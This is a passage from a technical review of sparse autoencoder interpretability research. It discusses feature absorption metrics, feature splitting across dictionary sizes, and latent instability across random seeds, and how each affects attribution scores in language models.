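The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and say that a wide range of values would work about as well. They consider the resulting rate an underestimate, because it leaves out words on which the main latent fires weakly and words on which several latents share the absorption. But Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of how often the procedure finds absorption where there is none.

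Because the metric relies on ablation, it is also limited to layers 0 to 17. Around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, attention moves information about the letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to produce the answer. Ablating latents at the word's position in later layers has almost no effect on the answer, so the measured absorption rate would be zero however much absorption there was.

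Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35. It was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with lower L0. It varied widely between letters and showed no clear trend across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, replaced ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. Let $q$ be the unit direction of the probe. A latent's contribution along it is $z_i \, d_i \cdot q$. If the main latents together contribute less than $x \cdot q$, the activation's own component along the probe, other latents with positive contributions count as absorbing. The score for the word is

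$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} z_i \, d_i \cdot q}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} z_i \, d_i \cdot q + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} z_i \, d_i \cdot q} .$$

This includes partial and shared absorption, which Karvonen and colleagues often saw when they inspected latents by hand. It also no longer provides evidence that the model uses the absorbed direction. With the default settings, any active latent with a positive contribution counts, however small. Forty latents that each have a cosine similarity of 0.015 with the probe, which could easily arise by chance, together add as much as one latent with a similarity of 0.6 if all have the same activation value.

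Chance overlap probably doesn't explain the main trends, though. It should matter more when more latents are active, but Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0. They also found that absorption increased in every kind of SAE as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE. All sizes had the same amount of training data, so the larger dictionaries may have been less fully trained, which could account for some of the increase.

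The training method can affect absorption more than dictionary size does. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 with BatchTopK and 0.05 with Matryoshka training, for dictionaries of 65,536 latents with an average L0 of 40 on Gemma-2-2B.

Most of these measurements concern spelling, which is unusual because each general case covers thousands of specific ones. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts in GPT-2.

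### Whether the probe is the right reference

Both metrics treat the probe's direction as the true general feature, and Karvonen and colleagues say they use the probes as ground truth. But nobody knows which features a language model has, and researchers chose "starts with S" because it is easy to label. If the model represents something else, a dictionary could fail to match the probe and still describe the model correctly. Shi and colleagues make this argument about latents that merge correlated features, and it applies to absorption too.

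*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) suggests that "is letter L" may be a combination of two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. A probe trained on both would find a direction that fits the combined label but may not match either feature. The procedure in *A is for Absorption* can handle a split into two latents that each cover many words. But if a letter had many features, each for a small group of words, adding the latent for any one group would barely raise the F1 score, and the metric could count some of these latents as absorbing latents.

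*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that a property can be read off linearly from any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one, so an accurate probe doesn't show that the network devotes a direction to the property. A probe may also find only one of several accurate directions. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) raises this possibility after finding that preventing a model from writing along the probes' directions hardly changed how well it judged text.

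Even a correct probe may give the wrong direction for attribution. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes the direction that best separates two classes, which logistic regression finds, from the direction along which an activation must move for the model to treat the property as changed. Attribution to a general feature requires the latter.

Some of the first-letter results hold despite these objections. No probe is needed to establish that "short" begins with S. Latent 6510 does not fire on it, so "starts with S" is a wrong description of when that latent fires, and anyone who uses it as a detector will miss words. The probes also worked on words outside their training data, which would be hard to explain if the model represented every word's first letter in an unrelated way. (This test may be easier than it looks, because variants of one word, such as "short"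 and "SHORT", could appear in both the training and test data.) It is still unclear whether the model uses a separate feature for the letter when it processes "short", or a single feature for the word that happens to include the letter.

More activations of the same kind would not settle this. Because $c$ never occurs without $p$, a dictionary with directions $p$ and $c$ and one with directions $p$ and $p + c$ fit every activation equally well. The evidence has to come from how later layers respond to activations that ordinary text doesn't produce. Let $F$ be the response of later layers, and compare

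$$F(p + c) - F(c) \quad \text{with} \quad F(p) - F(0) .$$

If the two differences are about equal, the general direction has about the same effect with or without the specific one, and a dictionary that separates them describes the model better. If later layers respond to the combination in a way we can't predict from their responses to each part, the single latent for $p + c$ may be the better description.

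For "short", this test would replace the component for S with the component for another letter, estimated from other words. If the letter is a separate feature, the model should output the new letter and still treat the word as meaning "short". Chanin and colleagues did part of this test when they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085. Their experiment shows that the model's spelling depends on that component, but not whether the model could still use the word in other ways without it.

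The test would also need controls. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares removing a probe's direction with removing random directions along which activations vary about as much, to check that the damage is specific to the probe's direction. It also reports a case in which removing the probe's direction changed the model's behavior without erasing the property the probe detects, so a single direction may not contain everything the model represents about a letter.

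Synthetic activations could at least show how often a metric is wrong. Chanin tests other SAE metrics on a synthetic model with 16,384 known features, 10,880 of which form hierarchies where a specific feature occurs only with its general one. He left out the absorption metric because it diagnoses one fault rather than measuring overall quality. The same data could provide the missing estimate of false positives for the projection metric, but not for the original metric, which needs a language model whose answers can change.

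## The same concept in dictionaries of different sizes

Dictionary size changes the credit that latents receive even without absorption. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer transformer. One dictionary had a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place, which is called feature splitting. One was for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII characters.

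The three narrow latents may be the model's real features, which the smaller dictionary had merged. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough SAE might find a set of "true features". But latents might keep splitting however large the dictionary gets. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the conjecture in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). If SAEs found such a set, there would be one right list of latents to credit, and a researcher would only need a dictionary large enough to contain it.

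### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The number of latents doubles from each SAE to the next, starting at 768 and ending at 98,304. L0 stays between 35 and 44, while the mean squared error falls from 2.72 to 1.14. They also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

Their first method, stitching, adds a latent $j$ from a larger dictionary to the reconstruction of a smaller one. Leaving out a small adjustment to the bias, the new reconstruction is

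$$\hat{x}_{\text{stitched}} = \hat{x}_{\text{small}} + z_j d_j .$$

If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the latent contains information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller dictionary already represents most of its information and the combined reconstruction counts that information twice.

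There are too many combinations to test, so they classify latents by cosine similarity. A latent in the larger dictionary is novel if its decoder direction has a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller one. They chose this cutoff by looking at the data, but a simple case gives almost the same number. Suppose the activation is $p + as$, where $p$ is a general direction, $s$ is a perpendicular detail, and both have unit length. A small dictionary with a latent only for $p$ leaves a squared error of $a^2$. Adding a latent from the larger dictionary that reconstructs $p + as$ exactly makes the sum $2p + as$, which has a squared error of 1. This lowers the error only if $a > 1$, which means the added latent's cosine similarity with $p$, $1/\sqrt{1 + a^2}$, is below 0.71.

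The two groups therefore differ in degree. A latent with a similarity of 0.6 counts as novel even though it repeats much of $p$, and one at 0.8 counts as a restatement even though it adds some detail. Leask and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.4 for the Gemma Scope dictionaries, so the simple case is incomplete.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) are novel compared with the smallest. One fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's mean squared error is 3.29 when this latent is active and 2.70 when it is not, compared with 2.52 and 2.23 for the larger dictionary. An attribution with the smaller dictionary could assign the phrase's effect only to the error term or to latents that fit the phrase badly. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*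 (Leask et al., 2024), an earlier workshop paper, warns that researchers may be using SAEs that lack features crucial to the task they study.

Reconstruction latents must be swapped in rather than added. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose similarity exceeded the cutoff, then replaced each connected group in the smaller dictionary with its counterpart in the larger one. They moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 this way. Adding novel latents lowered the error but raised L0, while swapping groups lowered both on average, so the larger dictionary represents similar information with fewer active latents.

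In some groups, one latent in the smaller dictionary splits into two in the larger one. In others, one latent in the larger dictionary is similar to several in the smaller one, which splitting alone would not produce.

### Latents that combine several concepts

Leask and colleagues explain these latents with an example in which three colors and three shapes occur independently. A small dictionary may have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary may have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The nine latents contain no new information, but training for sparsity favors them. Absorption has a similar cause but requires one feature to imply another, whereas color and shape are independent here.

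If large dictionaries combine concepts, it should be possible to decompose their latents. To do this, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. They trained it on the dictionary with 49,152 latents, using a BatchTopK rule. The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which are active for each original latent.

A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, divides into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system divides into those for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test such decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five descriptions. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared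 with 20% expected from guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so a broad hint such as "science" may often have been enough to identify the right one.

The meta-latents also resemble latents of ordinary small dictionaries. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that large dictionaries reuse directions that small ones contain.

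This decomposition is weaker evidence that the model builds "Einstein" from these parts. The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the other 45% may include something specific to Einstein. Related concepts could also have similar directions without the model computing one from the others. And a meta-SAE is itself an SAE of a chosen size, trained for sparsity, so another meta-SAE might divide the same latent differently.

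Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features. Small dictionaries miss information, and large ones contain latents that can be broken down further. They don't rule out canonical units, but their methods do not determine which dictionary size to use. They advise trying several sizes on the task at hand. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. They list one GPT-2 dictionary per size, so some of the differences may come from the random seed rather than size.

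### How splitting affects attribution scores

Suppose an output measure depends only on color, and a small dictionary's latent for "blue" has an attribution score of 1.0 on every prompt. One third of the prompts mention a circle, one third a square and one third a triangle. In the larger dictionary, the latents for "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" each score 1.0 on the prompts that mention their shape and zero on the others, so each averages 1/3 across all the prompts.

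| Dictionary | Average scores | Sum | Latents kept at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Large | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.0 | 0 |

Color appears in the circuit from the small dictionary but not in the one from the large dictionary, although the model and the total effect are the same. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 brings back the three latents but also admits every other latent with an average above 0.3. It would still miss a concept that had split into four. As with absorption, FVU and the error share may not reveal the problem.

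Summing over the three latents restores the total here, but this is not always so. Let latent $i$ in the small dictionary correspond to a group $G$ in the large one, whose values and directions are $z'_j$ and $d'_j$. With the same gradient $g$ for both dictionaries, the difference between the group's total score and the old latent's score is

$$\sum_{j \in G} (g \cdot d'_j)\, \Delta z'_j - (g \cdot d_i)\, \Delta z_i = g \cdot \Big( \sum_{j \in G} \Delta z'_j d'_j - \Delta z_i d_i \Big) .$$

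The totals agree if the group and the old latent change the activation by the same amount along $g$. Differences along other directions don't affect the score.

Combined latents often break this condition. Suppose the measure also depends on shape, and a square adds 0.6. "Blue square" then scores 1.6 on its prompts, so the group's average total is $(1 + 1.6 + 1)/3 = 1.2$. The extra 0.2 comes from shape, but the scores do not separate it from the effect of color because a single latent carries both. In the small dictionary, the latent for "square" would receive the 0.2. The sum over all latents and the error term is the same for both dictionaries, but a researcher would assign more of it to color with the larger one.

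Thresholds on how often a latent fires have a similar problem. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents the speaker when it answers as an assistant, plays a persona or writes a story. They looked for latents characteristic of a token position in Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with about 65,000 latents. They could not require a latent to fire on nearly every sample, because splitting might have divided the concept among several latents. So they assumed that a feature splits into 2.5 latents on average and kept latents that fire on at least $1/2.5 = 40\%$ of samples.

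Danilov and colleagues had no measurement of splitting for these dictionaries, so they took the 2.5 from work on other dictionaries, where the average number of latents per feature ranged from about 1.5 to 3. At the top of that range, an even split gives three latents that each fire on 33% of the samples, and the filter discards all three. They call the number a heuristic and note that other thresholds could change their counts.

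### Ablating one latent or several

The first-order scores in the equation above add by construction, but effects measured by ablation don't necessarily add. If the latents of a split concept fire on different prompts, they can't interact, and their average effects add up as in the table. But several latents may carry the same concept on one prompt. The next table shows three ways three such latents could combine to give a total effect of 1.

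| How the latents combine | Effect of removing one | Sum of the three single effects | Effect of removing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects add | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All three are necessary | 1 | 3 | 1 |

When any one latent is enough, testing them one at a time suggests that none of them matters. Attribution patching gives the same wrong answer because every gradient is zero, so adding up the scores doesn't recover the total. Integrated gradients along a path that reduces all three latents together would give each latent 1/3 in all three cases (treating the second rule as a sum capped at 1). Those scores add up to the correct total, but they can't be used to tell which case applies.

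*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) compares single and multiple ablations in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The SAE has 1,024 latents and reads the layer 9 residual stream at the last token of the prompt. For each of 16 names, at least one latent fires strongly when that name is the correct answer and weakly when it is the wrong one.

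Ablating one of the ten most selective latents lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts whose answer was the latent's own name, and hardly changed it on other prompts. (Munigety reports an average of 0.89 in a later experiment.) The logit difference was about 3.7 before ablation, so most of the model's preference remained. He then ablated several of these latents together and measured the effect over all prompts.

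| Latents ablated | Average logit difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the latents contribute to the answer but are not necessary, and that the network has redundant pathways. The single ablations support this better than the joint ones do. The ten latents stand for ten different names, so on any prompt, removing all ten removes at most one latent for the correct name. If each ablation affects only the prompts where its name is the answer, removing all ten should lower the average by about $0.67 \times 10/16 = 0.42$. The measured drop is 0.39, so the joint experiment is mostly an average of single ablations. It does not test what happens when every latent that carries a given name is removed.

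Most of the information about the name must come from somewhere else, and other latents are a likely source. When Munigety tested names that he had not used in training, three latents outside his top ten responded most strongly, each to several names. One responded to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. A later attention head can also copy the name from earlier in the prompt, and no ablation at layer 9 would prevent that. The SAE is small and was trained on 2,000 prompts of this one form, so the split between specific and shared latents may differ in a dictionary trained on general text.

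Danilov and colleagues found the same problem in a much larger dictionary. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behavior they already knew was connected to it. They suggest that other latents carry the same information, or that the model recovers it from another token. They give no figures for this check, so it shows only that the problem occurs in practice.

They chose steering instead, which adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream. Redundancy does not hide the effect of an added signal. But steering shows what a direction can do at a chosen strength, and a latent may contribute much less in ordinary use. Danilov and colleagues added twice the latent's peak activation, which they acknowledge takes the model outside its normal range. Between 40% and 72% of the 50 random directions per layer also passed their test for a consistent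 effect. Most of those effects fitted none of their categories, and none of these directions made the model behave like the assistant, so the kind of effect a direction has is better evidence than whether it has one.

### Whether the effects of latents add up

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far the effects of latents depart from a simple sum. For each prompt they take the 16 latents with the highest values and choose a random subset $S$ to keep. They remove the other latents' contributions from the activation and leave everything else in place, including the error term. Let $m(S)$ be the resulting output measure. They then look for the additive rule that best predicts it:

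$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i .$$

Their SAE additivity residual (SAR) is the share of the variance that this rule leaves unexplained,

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_S\big[(m(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_S[m(S)]} ,$$

where each latent has an even chance of being in $S$. If the rest of the model is an affine function of the activation over the tested range (a linear function plus a constant), the residual is exactly zero. In the earlier table it is zero when the effects add and $4/7$, or 0.57, in both of the other cases. The residual therefore detects an interaction without telling redundant latents from latents that only work together.

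Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B on three tasks. They fitted additive rules to some subsets, tested them on others, and measured two errors. Sign error is the share of subsets for which the rule predicts the wrong direction of change relative to keeping all 16 latents. Selection regret is the gap between the outcome of the rule's top-ranked subset and the best outcome, as a share of the range of outcomes. The table lists each error's rank correlations with FVU and with the residual.

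| Correlation | Copying | Verb agreement | Choosing between two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU with sign error | −0.080 | −0.114 | −0.013 |
| FVU with regret | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| SAR with sign error | 0.269 | 0.430 | 0.396 |
| SAR with regret | 0.220 | 0.235 | 0.199 |

FVU barely predicted either error, so choosing the dictionary that reconstructs best would not reliably give latents whose effects add. The positive correlations for SAR are less surprising, because SAR measures how badly the additive rule fails on the same subsets.

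The experiment's design partly explains the weak result for FVU. The error term stays fixed during every intervention, so a poor reconstruction does not itself disturb the activation. The correlations also pool 1,800 measurements per task, which mixes differences between prompts with differences between the six dictionaries. A dictionary with a better average reconstruction could still have more additive effects overall, but six dictionaries are too few to tell.

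Interactions between latents were often small. Across 18 combinations of larger models and tasks, the additive rule's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the measured outcomes. Adding a term for each pair of latents raised this to 0.996. In most comparisons, the residual was lower at later layers, where less of the model remains to combine the latents nonlinearly. It also usually fell when Ma and colleagues halved the contributions instead of removing them.

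Steering was much less additive. For combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B, tested on a set of exam questions, the additive rule reached a rank correlation of only 0.587 and left 64% of the variance unexplained.

Summing over a group therefore seems reasonable for modest changes to latents that are already active, and risky for large additions. But Ma and colleagues chose latents by their activation values, not by whether they share a concept. Latents that share a concept are the most likely to be redundant, so their interactions could be stronger than these averages.

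### Latents that recur in larger dictionaries

Some latents change little when the dictionary grows. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, trained SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 latents on each layer of a six-layer transformer that generates molecules as text strings in SMILES notation. They counted a latent as recovered if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of some latent in the larger dictionary. The best match for a random direction is about 0.16.

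| Layer | 2,048 to 4,096 | 2,048 to 8,192 | 4,096 to 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.3% | 46.6% | 22.7% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 71.8% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 49.2% | 74.2% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 38.4% | 65.2% |
| 4 | 45.1% | 27.3% | 60.7% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 26.7% | 52.8% |

At layer 1, 82% of the latents in the middle dictionary recur in the largest one, which suggests that not every latent depends on an arbitrary choice of dictionary size. Varadi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model relies on a stable set of low-level representations at that layer. However, no other figure exceeds 80%, and recovery is much lower at layer 0, even though that layer is earlier. From layer 1 onward, recovery declines with depth, and at layer 5 only about a quarter of the smallest dictionary's latents recur in the largest.

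These results are compatible with those of Leask and colleagues, who instead counted how many latents in a larger dictionary lack a counterpart in a smaller one. Even at layer 1, if each recovered latent has a different partner, those partners make up only 41% of the largest dictionary. The rest could be new latents or narrower versions of old ones. Molecules also have a much smaller vocabulary and stricter rules than ordinary language, which may make their basic features easier to recover.

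Latents in dictionaries of different sizes can share a decoder direction but have different attribution scores. A comparison of decoder directions would count an absorbed general latent as recovered, even though its attribution score falls to zero in the cases where it no longer fires.

Varadi and colleagues also tested whether the same latents fire when a molecule is written differently. One molecule has many valid SMILES strings, which list its atoms in different orders. For two strings of the same molecule, they divided the number of latents active for both by the number active for either. At layer 1, this overlap rose from 0.68 in the smallest dictionary to 0.94 in the largest, but at layer 5 it fell from 0.60 to 0.22. All the dictionaries were applied to the same model, so the change comes from the dictionaries. At layer 5, an attribution would depend much more on which string was used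 with the largest dictionary than with the smallest.

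## Dictionaries trained from different random seeds

Two dictionaries with the same size, training data and settings can lead to different attributions if they are trained from different random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights, and different starting weights can produce different latents. Researchers have no reason to prefer one seed to another, so any part of an attribution that changes with the seed is an artifact of training.

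### Matching the latents of two runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Because the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, they first paired latents across the SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

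"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained from different random seeds on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and they shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of lacking a counterpart in each other run, independently across runs, only about 1% would lack one in all eight, since $0.58^8 \approx 0.013$. Some latents therefore recur across many runs, while others appear in only one.

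The unshared latents are often interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent matched with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words. So a clear label is no evidence that another run would produce the same latent.

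The share of latents that the runs had in common fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number active at a time (L0), and it rose with longer training. They doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences between runs. Absorption becomes less common as L0 rises, so if it were the main cause, raising L0 should have made the runs more alike.

The activation function also affected how many latents were shared across seeds. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on their activations had more latents in common than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries found that over 90% of latents were shared.

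Public dictionaries may not reveal the effect of the random seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. The Gemma-2-2B results on grammar circuits and absorption use this collection, so they don't show what would have changed with another seed.

### How often a latent reappears

A comparison of two runs shows whether a latent recurs once, but not how reliably it recurs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. They took one SAE as the reference and estimated each latent's reappearance probability from the other 95:

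$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \max_j \; d_i^{(0)} \cdot d_j^{(k)} \ge 0.7 \Big\} .$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the latent's decoder direction in the reference SAE, $d_j^{(k)}$ is a direction in run $k$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average probability over all latents was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They compared several kinds of SAE at the same layer.

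| Activation rule | L0 | FVU | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 16.7% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 11.6% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 13.8% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 10.8% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE has the most stable latents and the largest error term. An attribution based on it would probably be easier to reproduce with another seed, but more of the credit could go to the error term.

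Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it leveled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens. Dictionary size had no consistent effect. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowered the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

The stable latents seem to reflect something about the trained model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automated labels for these SAEs' latents could still score well, so checking whether latents reappeared across seeds revealed a failure that the interpretability score did not.

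### Weak latents in a shared subspace

The seed would matter less for attribution if the latents that change between seeds had little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing randomly chosen latents from the reconstruction. Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. The unstable group fired about 1.6 times as often in total, but removing it harmed the reconstruction and raised next-token loss much less than removing the stable group did.

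Unstable latents also tend to respond to spelling. Among well-scoring labels, 39% of those for unstable latents contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable latents. The loss test averages over ordinary text, so unstable latents could matter much more than it indicates on a spelling task such as naming a word's first letter.

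Individual unstable latents rarely recur, but their directions lie in a similar region in every run. A linear classifier trained to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run did almost as well in another, with an F1 score of about 0.7. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also captured other runs' unstable latents nearly as well as their own.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs learn different bases for the same subspace. They built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, but the subspace they spanned was much more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

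If this explanation is right, it may be better to assign credit to a group of unstable latents than to any one of them. As with split latents, two groups receive the same total credit if they change the activation by the same amount along the gradient. Groups from two dictionaries may span the same subspace and still receive different totals, because the dictionaries may reconstruct different amounts of the part of the activation that lies in it.

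The subspace is also large. Gerasimov and colleagues measure its effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions uses. For unstable latents it is 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for stable latents. A random vector would have around 60% of its squared length in a subspace of that size, so knowing that an effect lies there narrows down its source very little. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that their artificial example shows one way instability can arise, and does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

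### Two figures that measure different things

The figures of 30% and 0.75 seem to conflict because both are shares of latents found again: the average reappearance probability is the expected share of latents with a counterpart in one other run. However, Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule, which also requires the encoder directions to match. They also used a larger model, a dictionary eight times as large, and the output of an MLP instead of the residual stream.

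The requirement for one-to-one partners makes little difference. Both groups compared it with simply taking the most similar latent, and the results hardly changed.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) also trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, at layer 6, and also counted a latent as shared if its best decoder similarity was at least 0.7. They found that only 47% of latents were shared. Their dictionaries had 3,072 latents and were trained on 5 million activations, while those of Gerasimov and colleagues had 16,384 latents and were trained on a billion tokens. Even with the same model and matching rule, the fraction of shared latents depends heavily on how the SAEs are trained.

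None of these figures measures how much credit goes to shared latents. Suppose 30 of 100 latents are shared. If each shared latent has a score of 4 and each of the others has a score of 1, the shared latents receive $120/190$ of the credit, or 63%. If the scores are reversed, they receive $30/310$, or 10%. The 30% figure is therefore a reason to distrust a list of latents until someone repeats the attribution with a dictionary trained from another seed. The average of 0.75 and the removal test together suggest that most of the credit might go to matching latents in the repeat, at least on ordinary text in GPT-2.

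Delisle and Tan found a serious exception when they ranked latents by how much ablating each one increased the next-token loss. In GPT-2, the top of this ranking was its least reproducible part, with only 5.5% of the top 50 latents shared between seeds, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary.

This does not contradict the removal test outright, because Delisle and Tan looked at the 50 most important latents, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples. Across the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility, but researchers usually interpret the most important latents.

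### Equal reconstruction with different credit

Delisle and Tan trace the exception to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain token positions. Because of these values, 97% of the variance in their GPT-2 activations lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). An SAE must reconstruct this direction well to have low error, but it can do so in many ways.

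They prove this for an activation that consists only of a multiple of one direction, $x = a v$, where $v$ has unit length. Take any unit vector $u$ perpendicular to $v$ and an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees. For positive $a$, two latents are enough:

$$d_{+} = \cos\theta \, v + \sin\theta \, u, \qquad d_{-} = \cos\theta \, v - \sin\theta \, u, \qquad z_{+} = z_{-} = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta} .$$

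The parts along $u$ cancel, and the sum is exactly $a v$. Two more latents, with the opposite directions, cover negative $a$. Any choice of $u$ and $\theta$ works, so infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct the activation with no error. If a second dictionary uses the same $\theta$ but replaces $u$ with a vector $u'$ perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity between any latent in one dictionary and any latent in the other is $\pm\cos^2\theta$. This approaches zero as $\theta$ approaches 90°.

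The attribution scores depend on the choice of dictionary. Let $a = 1$ and $\theta = 60°$, and suppose the gradient $g$ satisfies $g \cdot v = 1$, $g \cdot u = 1$ and $g \cdot u' = 0$. With a baseline activation of zero, the latents receive the following scores.

| Latents used | Attribution scores | Total | Error term | Sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One along $v$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
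| Two tilted toward $\pm u$ | 1.37 and −0.37 | 1.00 | 0 | 2 |
| Two tilted toward $\pm u'$ | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 2 |

No latent in one row has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a latent in another row, so none would count as shared. A researcher could find one cause, two opposing causes or two equal causes, depending on the dictionary. FVU is zero in all three cases, so the researcher cannot use it to choose between the dictionaries.

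Ablation is misleading here too. With the two latents tilted toward $\pm u$, removing both leaves a squared error of 1, which is the whole activation. Removing only one leaves the same squared error, but three quarters of it lies along $u$, because the removed latent no longer cancels the other's component in that direction. At an angle of 80 degrees, removing one latent causes about eight times the squared error of removing both. Each latent then seems extremely important because of its component along $u$, which normally has no effect.

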